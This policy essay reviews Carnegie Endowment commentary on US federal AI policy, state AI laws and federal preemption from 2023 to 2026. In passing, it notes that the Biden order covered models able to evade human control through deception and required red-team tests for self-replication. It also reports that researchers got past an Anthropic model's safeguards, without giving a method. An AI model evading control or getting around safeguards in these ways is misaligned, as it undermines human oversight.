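# Carnegie Endowment commentary on US federal AI policy from Biden to Trump

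## The change in federal policy and who at Carnegie writes about it

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a Washington think tank whose scholars study international affairs. Since 2023 some of them have also written about how the US government should regulate artificial intelligence and how much it should leave to the states, which is a mostly domestic question. Federal policy changed course in those years. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required large AI developers to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and his administration has since favored few rules for the industry and opposed state laws that add more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, attributes that opposition to a concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. The presidents made most of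 these policy changes by executive order, without a new law from Congress.

### Executive orders, statutes and preemption

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). The reporting duties in Biden's order, for instance, rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950. An order can also direct how agencies use powers they already have, such as bringing lawsuits, drafting rules or setting terms for grants that Congress left to their discretion. It cannot appropriate money, and it cannot impose a new duty on a company or a state unless existing law authorizes it. The next president can revoke it with a signature. A statute needs a majority in both chambers and the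 president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and it remains in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, in which the displacement follows from what federal law does. The 2019 edition divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add to it. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's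 goals.

Implied preemption requires federal law that a state law can conflict with. There was little such law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, by Carnegie fellows Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), described California as filling a void left by Congress. The argument is therefore mainly about express preemption, meaning whether Congress should pass a statute that displaces state AI laws and what, if anything, the statute should put in their place. An executive order cannot displace state laws on its own. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws "gives agencies a list of tasks", as Phillips-Robins put it in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, a joint commentary by Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025). An agency's regulation can preempt state law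 only where a statute gives the agency power over the subject, and the courts ultimately decide whether it does.

Much of the dispute concerns the difference between development, which is building and training a model, and deployment, which is using it in a setting such as hiring or lending. A company typically trains a model once and sells it across the country, so a state that sets conditions on training in effect sets them for customers everywhere. A rule on how employers in the state may use AI to screen applicants has a much narrower effect, and states have long regulated employment discrimination. Someone who accepts this reasoning could want Congress to take over regulating development and leave deployment to the states. In the joint commentary, Jon Bateman found that states were already mostly regulating use within their own borders. He treated Colorado's AI Act as different because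 it puts heavy new burdens on developers and could have effects nationwide.

Actual statutes mix rules on development with rules on deployment. Colorado's law covers both developers and deployers. SB 53, the California law on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that developed a model using more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Yet some of its duties arise only when a company releases a model, and others concern the company's internal use. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also defines "deploy" more narrowly than the policy debate does, as making a model available to a third party. An employer that screens applicants with someone else's model is therefore not deploying it under SB 53. A federal statute that preempted state rules on "development" would have to specify which of these duties it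 covered.

### The sequence of events

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the Biden order).
- November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing and standards body.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which makes American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy.
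- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years.
- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes its AI strategy, the AI Action Plan.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws (the December 2025 order).
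- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order creating voluntary government testing of frontier models before release (the June 2026 order).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections.

Trump kept part of Biden's AI policy in January 2025. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, published the day after the rescission, Frazier (2025) pointed out that Trump had left in force a separate, days-old Biden order on data centers and their energy supply. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thought Trump might have made the exception because he wanted the AI sector to grow.

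The midterms gave Democrats control of Congress. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for legislation on both AI systems and data centers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Republicans now need Democratic votes to preempt state laws, while Democrats can regulate developers only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority.

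### Carnegie's programs and authors

The commentary comes from four parts of the endowment.

| Program | Writers | What the program covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and International Affairs | Pouget, Bateman, Phillips-Robins, Leicht, Singer; Fu as a visiting scholar | Governance and large-scale risks of new technologies |
| Carnegie California | Kohler | California and the West Coast in national and global debates |
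| Carnegie India | Sahu, Mohanty | Policy questions as seen from New Delhi |
| Asia Program | Sheehan | Asian politics, security and technology, including China's AI policy |

The first of these programs, which Jon Bateman co-directs, has produced most of the work on federal policy. Anton Leicht studies the political economy of AI, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins worked there on emerging technology and national security before moving to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Scott Singer works on frontier AI governance and US-China relations and co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative.

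Carnegie attaches a notice to its publications that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are the authors' own. The authors do contradict one another in print. In the joint commentary on the December 2025 order, Leicht called the technology companies surprisingly quiet about it. Singer found their silence unsurprising, because an order bound for years of litigation gives companies more legal uncertainty. Carnegie therefore has no single view of preemption, and each view in its commentary belongs to a particular person at a particular date.

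### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Some of those people helped shape state policy before they commented on federal attempts to override it. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and asked three people to advise him on what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president and a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Four of the report's 23 named contributors are listed with a Carnegie affiliation. Cuéllar was one of the three co-leads and Singer one of the two lead writers. Ian Klaus, the founding director of Carnegie California, was in the writing and editing group,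 and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, was a senior adviser. All of them took part in a personal capacity.

The report starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an international scientific report on AI safety. Lawmakers who act early, on thin evidence, may write useless rules, but the harm may already have happened by the time they have strong evidence. Bommasani and colleagues answer that early laws should produce evidence. Under the slogan "trust but verify", they argue that the state should build on developers' expertise, since developers know the most about their own systems, but also make sure that outsiders can check what the companies claim. They cite as warnings the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry, where firms documented climate risks internally. From these they derive eight principles,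 which favor public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds for coverage that the state can revise. They take no side on any particular bill.

SB 53 followed three months later and drew on the report. The legislature's findings credit the working group with "sound principles" and repeat several of them almost word for word. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. But the report did not originate the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener had introduced on 7 January 2025, before even the draft report appeared. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency, but the matching finding in the statute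 omits third-party evaluations. That omission fits the bill's history, since legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies must still describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require audits, so the "verify" half of the slogan is weaker in the law than in the report.

In a joint statement released by the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the three co-leads welcomed the law in measured terms, writing that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The statement identifies Cuéllar as a former judge and does not mention Carnegie.

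Cuéllar is also connected to the subject through Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 15 January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down as president in July. Six days later Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. On 4 August the company made him its first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, and he left the trust to take the job. Avril Haines became Carnegie's president on 28 September. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but Cuéllar took both posts there after the report and the law, so the posts cannot by themselves explain either. They are more relevant to what came next, because for about six months, including when the June 2026 order was issued, Carnegie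 was publishing on AI policy while its president was a trustee of a company that the policy affected.

### What the authors' stake implies

SB 53 is built partly on work by Singer and Klaus, so they have a stake in whether a federal statute displaces it. Singer disclosed this in October 2025, in a footnote to the article he wrote with Phillips-Robins about the law. The joint commentary of December 2025, in which he defended SB 53 against the administration, has no such note. More writers had a connection to the law by November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) offered detailed guidance on carrying it out. Singer was the lead writer, and his coauthors included Bateman, Klaus, Kohler, Phillips-Robins and Cuéllar.

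That stake is a good reason to look for outside evidence when these authors assess the law itself. Singer argued in December 2025 that SB 53 was a compromise with "industry buy-in", and that preemption could disturb it and harm the companies themselves. The committee's analysis supports him only in part. It lists Anthropic as a supporter, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

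The authors do not necessarily oppose federal law, though. Bommasani and colleagues wanted California to avoid a "patchwork" of conflicting rules and to keep a path open for federal action that gives consumers comparable protection. Similarly, a clause in SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Singer and Phillips-Robins praised the clause as a template for fitting state and federal oversight together. Given their stake, one would expect the authors to resist a federal law that removes state rules without replacing them, but to be much less resistant to a federal standard of similar strength.

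People without that stake have also argued against a bare override. Bateman, who had no part in the 2025 report, argued that December that state laws were doing little to hold the industry back. He pointed to the trillions of dollars in market value that AI companies had gained while states were said to be stifling them. His evidence has a weakness that is unrelated to who wrote the article. Companies might have grown even faster without the state laws, and Colorado had already delayed the one law that the order singled out.

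## The Biden order, its repeal and government testing of frontier models

The case for Congress overriding state AI laws depends partly on what the federal government itself does about frontier models. Biden required developers to report on their largest models. Trump revoked that requirement and, a little over sixteen months later, invited developers to submit models for testing.

### The reporting duty

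The Biden order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

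A company cannot be sure of a model's abilities before training it, so the order also set a threshold that a company could apply in advance. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking if its theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

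The reports had to cover training plans, who owned the model's weights (its parameters) and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. NIST, the standards agency within Commerce, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. These requirements covered only disclosure and did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

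The legal basis helps to explain why the order went no further. The Defense Production Act is a law for securing industrial supplies, and the order presented the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI. That is a natural basis for asking companies what they are building and how they protect it, but a less obvious one for deciding what they may sell. The order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud services. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreigners who trained large, potentially dangerous models on their machines.

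### Pouget's argument about Europe

Two days after Biden signed the order, Pouget (2023) argued in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* that the order would help the European Union finish its AI Act. Rules for the most capable models were among the last points in dispute. Some member states hoped to build up companies such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and feared that regulating alone would hold back European firms and favor American ones. Some Europeans also suspected that the leading American developers wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Others doubted that the US government would ever act against its own industry.

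Pouget thought the order answered that last doubt. Leading labs had already signed voluntary commitments, which he called "cold comfort to Europeans", but the order moved toward enforceable requirements. He also expected EU negotiators to find its details useful, since they could borrow its definition of a dangerous model and its list of information to demand. They could also copy its flexibility by leaving technical details to "delegated" or "implementing" acts, which EU institutions can adopt after a law has passed.

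The assurance lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect that August. A government that had accepted those duties because Washington was regulating too would then have been in the position it had feared. Pouget had cautioned that an order must work within existing authorities and that legislation from Congress "remains crucial", but this concerned how much an order could require. He did not discuss the possibility that the next president would revoke it, which turned out to be the larger weakness.

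He was more accurate on definitions. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities high enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU used the same kind of measure as the Biden order but set the threshold ten times lower, so the Act covers some models that the order would not have covered. The Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, as Pouget had suggested for such details. The resemblance does not prove that negotiators took the idea from Washington. California's SB 53 kept the order's exact figure.

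### Forecasts for the second Trump administration

A month before the revocation, *What’s Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (Sahu and Mohanty, 2024) correctly predicted that Trump would repeal the Biden order, though he had already promised to do so in public and in his election platform.

Their forecast about companies was riskier. They thought developers would keep most of the voluntary commitments made under Biden, because testing unreleased models for security problems served their own interests. They expected companies to become less open about other matters, such as their governance and outside audits. The prediction about testing has held up so far. In May 2026 CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already done sophisticated security testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition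 with China*. But companies may also have volunteered because they expected testing to become compulsory. The White House was preparing an order on frontier models that same month and had reportedly considered mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

Sahu and Mohanty also wrote that AISI's position "appears secure". They pointed to its support in both parties and to an argument that should appeal to an "America First" president, that if the United States did not evaluate American models, institutes in Britain, the EU and Singapore might do it instead. The institute did survive, but the Commerce Department took "safety" out of its name in June 2025, and a month later the AI Action Plan focused the institute's work on threats to national security. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*,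 by Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie's technology program, describes that work as evaluating models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. Sahu and Mohanty were therefore right that the institute had strategic value for Trump, and this probably helped it survive.

It is harder to call the center "secure" in November 2026. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Unpublished tests can still help a developer fix a model, but they don't provide the outside scrutiny that Cuéllar, Singer and their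 coauthors had recommended to California.

Other Carnegie writers had been less confident about the center. Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025 that it would need adequate resources and a basis in statute to carry out its tasks under the plan. That September, Fu and Phillips-Robins called CAISI the right place to build federal expertise but judged that it trailed its UK counterpart. The later trouble supports Winter-Levy's point about a statute, because a department can rename or redirect an office it set up itself. Congress could write the center's independence and a duty to publish into law.

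### The AI Action Plan

The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Just Security's (2025) notes for a podcast on which Winter-Levy discussed the plan. In his article, Winter-Levy found more continuity with Biden than the administration's rhetoric suggested. Both presidents wanted to build up American AI companies, have government agencies adopt AI, and speed up permits for the energy and computing that large models need. He welcomed the plan's support for biosecurity and for research into how models work and how to control them. He also welcomed a proposed center through which AI companies and the government would share incident reports.

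Most of his criticism concerned conflicts between the plan and the administration's other policies:

- Chips: The plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing power, but a week earlier the administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. Sahu and Mohanty had expected export controls on China to gain momentum, so this decision also counts against their forecast.
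- Staff: About half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, yet the plan did not mention immigration while the administration was making entry harder for skilled workers. Its cuts to the federal workforce often fell on newer employees, who tended to have more of the technical skills that CAISI needed.
- Allies: The plan wanted allies to build on American technology, but the administration was imposing tariffs on them, and foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers.

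Winter-Levy left open whether the plan would become more than an aspirational document. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) partly answered that question. It counted only progress that the public could verify, and found that a majority of the 103 recommendations had made some by 27 August 2026. That is a better record than his doubts might have suggested, but it does not address most of his objections. A count of progress on the plan's own recommendations does not measure the harm done by immigration or tariff policies that the plan left out.

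### The June 2026 order and the comparison with China

The June 2026 order responded to the hacking abilities of new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off that day, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he did not want to put that lead at risk. According to Sheehan, the earlier version provided for government testing 90 days before a model's release, and the version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days. Roll Call describes the period slightly differently, reporting that developers may give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", selected organizations that receive it early. On that reading, 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer much less.

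Trump's order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that this process is classified, that it measures cyber capabilities, and that the order explicitly states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order offers the government early access to the models themselves without requiring anything of companies, whereas Biden had required companies to hand over information about their models but not the models.

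Sheehan, writing the day after the signing, disputed the reason Trump had given for the delay. He argued that regulation need not make a country fall behind in AI, since China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. China began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms and has since issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to register generative AI models and test them before public release. Testers ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social subjects, and it must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent of them. Companies must screen their training data in a similar way.

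Sheehan acknowledged that these rules burdened companies. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were already well behind American ones when the regulation took effect. Yet Chinese companies later built models that rivaled American ones in capability and beat them in efficiency, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. Sheehan partly credited China's approach to regulation. It has issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often, and left many details to technical standards that companies help to write. Regulators who understood little about algorithms in 2022 learned through years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable. He thought CAISI's work with developers could give American officials similar experience.

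A single case like China's is enough to refute the claim that a country cannot regulate AI heavily and stay competitive. It does not show that regulation is harmless, because China might have caught up sooner without the rules. The case is also hard to interpret because Sheehan held that policy matters far less than capital, research talent and computing power. If those strengths helped Chinese companies succeed despite heavy regulation, a country with less of them might not do as well. However, the United States has more capital and computing power than China, and none of the American proposals under serious consideration would have imposed nearly as heavy a burden as China's rules. His comparison is therefore fairly persuasive as evidence that the United States could adopt a light testing requirement and stay competitive.

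### The limits of a voluntary scheme

Sheehan's evidence comes from binding rules, so it supports going further than the order he was defending. Under the order, a developer can decline to show the government its model, and the developer with the weakest safety practices may have the most reason to refuse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but said he "would go farther". In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to require Energy Department reviews of advanced AI systems.

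The government soon showed that it could still use compulsion outside the scheme. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had taken the finding to the treasury secretary. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

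The shutdown weakens the objection that developers can ignore a voluntary scheme, since a company that fears an export order has a reason to cooperate. But that pressure is unpredictable and its legal basis uncertain. Rasser points out that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the directive within two weeks. Rasser also argues that the government lacks both a trusted process for judging such security claims and remedies short of a shutdown. Agencies were still writing the testing framework in June, so the episode does not show how the framework would have handled the Amazon finding.

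The White House completed the framework on time in August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret, but the secrecy undercuts one of Sheehan's arguments for rules of this kind, that verifying companies' claims would increase public confidence. The public cannot work out which models Trump's order covers, as it roughly could from the threshold published in the Biden order.

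By September 2026 several leading developers were calling for slower frontier development as well as testing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) considered what a slowdown would require of the government. Leicht thought companies should first agree on a standard and a way to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to their cooperation, possibly including antitrust rules, write the standard into law so that no developer could defect, and eventually extend it to other countries. He thought voluntary action would not be enough because almost as much risk would remain if one major developer refused. He saw little interest from Trump and did not expect Congress to act in time. Singer put more weight on tools that would let companies prove they were keeping their promises, and warned that the science behind these tools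 was still at an early stage.

Sheehan's comparison is of little use in judging this proposal, because the Chinese rules he described delayed the deployment of models, whereas the developers were asking to slow development itself. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Until it changes, the US government would be taking a risk by slowing American developers, and China's experience with regulation does not show how large that risk is.

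## When Congress should override state AI laws

Federal testing is voluntary, so the binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written two months after the Senate dropped the moratorium, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress had treated earlier technologies to work out when it should override rules like these.

### The principle and the three grounds

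Fu and Phillips-Robins start from an economic theory of federalism, which assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies. A state that regulates mortgage lending mostly affects its own residents, whereas one that regulates model training puts some of the burden on people who cannot vote there. The theory favors state regulation when markets differ from place to place and local officials know them well, and federal regulation when uniform rules let companies produce on a large scale. Fu and Phillips-Robins treat this as a matter of degree, and they find three main purposes behind past preemption.

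The most common reason for overriding state law was to keep conflicting state rules from splitting a national industry. In 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and replaced state airspace law with a single federal system. In 1978, it barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Food manufacturers asked for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own nutrition labels. Congress agreed, but it wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them.

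Car emissions followed a similar course. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that the state was a special case. They asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering limits too. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, letting only California seek a waiver. The industry could accept two standards but not more. The authors conclude from such cases that the best time to preempt is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. Companies then fear additional state laws more than a single federal rule, so a compromise with supporters of regulation becomes possible.

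Congress has also acted against a single outlier state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins derive three conditions for acting against an outlier:

- The state has adopted a rule that sets it apart from the others.
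- The rule is flawed in substance.
- The rule has a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice.

Vermont met all three conditions. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them.

The remaining purpose was to use expertise that states could not easily match. Congress widened the powers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the twentieth century, and wrote express preemption into laws on packaging in 1966 and medical devices in 1976. The FDA now employs thousands of scientists. After reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966, Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

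In nearly all these cases Congress replaced the state rules with federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that it may have to do so. They cite a Supreme Court ruling, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme regulating the private actors involved. The ruling struck down a federal ban on states' authorizing sports betting, which restricted state legislatures instead of regulating bookmakers or bettors. On this reading, Congress has to decide how it wants to regulate AI before it can decide which state laws to displace.

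### What the test implied in 2025

The Carnegie commentary then examined whether state AI laws were already causing the kind of trouble that had led Congress to override state laws before. It cited a count by the NYU Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states had passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Most were narrow, and many regulated very little. The figures below are numbers of states, and a state can appear in more than one row.

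| What the 2024 laws did | States |
|---|---|
| Banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery | 22 |
| Restricted AI in political advertising, or required advertisers to disclose it | 17 |
| Set up bodies to study AI's use and effects | 16 |
| Funded research on uses of AI | 15 |
| Limited the use of a person's likeness or voice | 3 |
| Put broad duties on AI development | 1 (Colorado) |

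Colorado's AI Act covered systems that help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, jobs, health care and education. Developers would have had to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins agreed with the law's critics that this was a significant expansion. Courts usually hold someone liable for discrimination after it has happened, mostly the employer or landlord, whereas Colorado's law placed duties on the developer before anyone had used the software.

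Even so, they thought Colorado met only two of the three conditions for an outlier. It stood alone, and its governor, Jared Polis, had reservations, but other states were not following its example. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had cut its version down to little more than a ban on intentional misuse and some duties for state agencies.

They concluded that Congress did not need to preempt state AI law across the board. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, where fixed costs are high and developers sell much the same product everywhere. National security risks seemed to them an obvious place to start, since federal agencies have the relevant scientists and can recruit more. They saw transparency rules for developers as another, but thought state experiments might still be useful for a while. They would let the states regulate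 most uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions and self-driving cars.

The history only partly supports this advice. The outlier conditions rest largely on one case, and the condition that a rule be flawed is harder to apply to AI than it was to Vermont's labels, because experts disagree about how large AI's risks are. The authors also concede that Congress has not always struck the right balance. Congress's usual practice is good evidence of what is politically feasible but weaker evidence of what Congress should do.

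### Preemption without a federal replacement

The 1978 airline law looks like a counterexample to the pattern of Congress replacing state rules with federal ones. Congress barred state rules on fares and routes and cut its own so that competition would set both. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) uses this law and the Internet Tax Freedom Act to show that deregulatory preemption has precedent and is not always unwise.

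Bullock still opposed the moratorium because it was so broad. The airline law let states license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. By 1978 governments had also regulated air travel for decades, so Congress knew what it was giving up. The moratorium would have covered almost every law aimed at AI, before anyone could know which rules the technology would need. Bullock compares it to a ban on state regulation of electricity soon after its invention, which would have left the federal government to license electricians and respond to blackouts.

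The airline law also complicates the constitutional argument. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court called it valid preemption because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes, subject only to federal limits. Congress may therefore not need to write a full set of replacement rules. Supporters of a bare override could argue that it gives AI developers a similar right. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, doubts that the moratorium would have been constitutional, since it would have barred state laws even if they did not conflict with federal law. No court ruled on the question because the proposal never became law.

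The replacement principle therefore needs an exception. Congress can reasonably remove state rules without replacing them if it has concluded that a narrow, well-understood activity needs no such rules from anyone. That conclusion seems hard to justify for frontier models, since even the White House wants to test them for hacking ability.

### Costs before conflict

Fu and Phillips-Robins found little need for uniformity in 2025, partly because state laws did not yet conflict. Libertarian critics think this is too strict a test for overriding state laws. A company that operates nationally has to find out what each state requires, even if it could obey every law at once. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, which counts about 100 AI measures in 38 states in 2025, argues that large firms can afford the lawyers for this but start-ups cannot. Londono (2026), in *The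 Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, similarly calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

The critics are right that varied state laws can impose costs on companies even when the laws don't conflict. The paper's own theory implies this, since it compares what companies lose from varied rules with what residents gain from local ones, and companies can lose a good deal without a conflict. But the number of laws is a poor measure of that loss. Many of the 107 laws in 2024 set up study groups or research grants, which cost developers nothing. The start-up argument also fits some laws much better than others. The heaviest duties in the state frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas a rule on hiring software can reach any employer that uses it.

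Some of the costs don't come from differences between state laws. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to rules that Colorado was drafting for its new law. He asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. A federal rule with the same content and timetable would raise the same objections. These are reasons to write lighter rules, and they support preemption only if the federal rules turn out to be lighter.

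Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. If one state's regulator is too cautious, a company can at least sell in other states. The risk is greater if the federal regulator can block a release. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single federal decision had already had a wide effect that June, when the Commerce Department's licensing demand took two Anthropic models offline for everyone.

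Bullock acknowledges that premature state rules can become locked in, which is an argument for preempting them early. The advice to wait also assumes that Congress can act quickly once a state goes too far, as it did with Vermont, but Bullock notes that polarization makes such targeted statutes harder to pass today than in the twentieth century. Three states have since passed frontier laws, and Congress has not yet responded with its own.

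### Separating development from deployment

Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested dividing development from deployment as "one natural place to start". The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, adopted that division. For three years, it would bar states from specifically regulating model development, while leaving them free to regulate how companies offer and use AI.

*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the division does not work. It says a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot retrain it, so only the developer can correct a bias or stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. It adds that few AI systems discriminate by design, so proving discrimination may depend on training records that only the developer holds.

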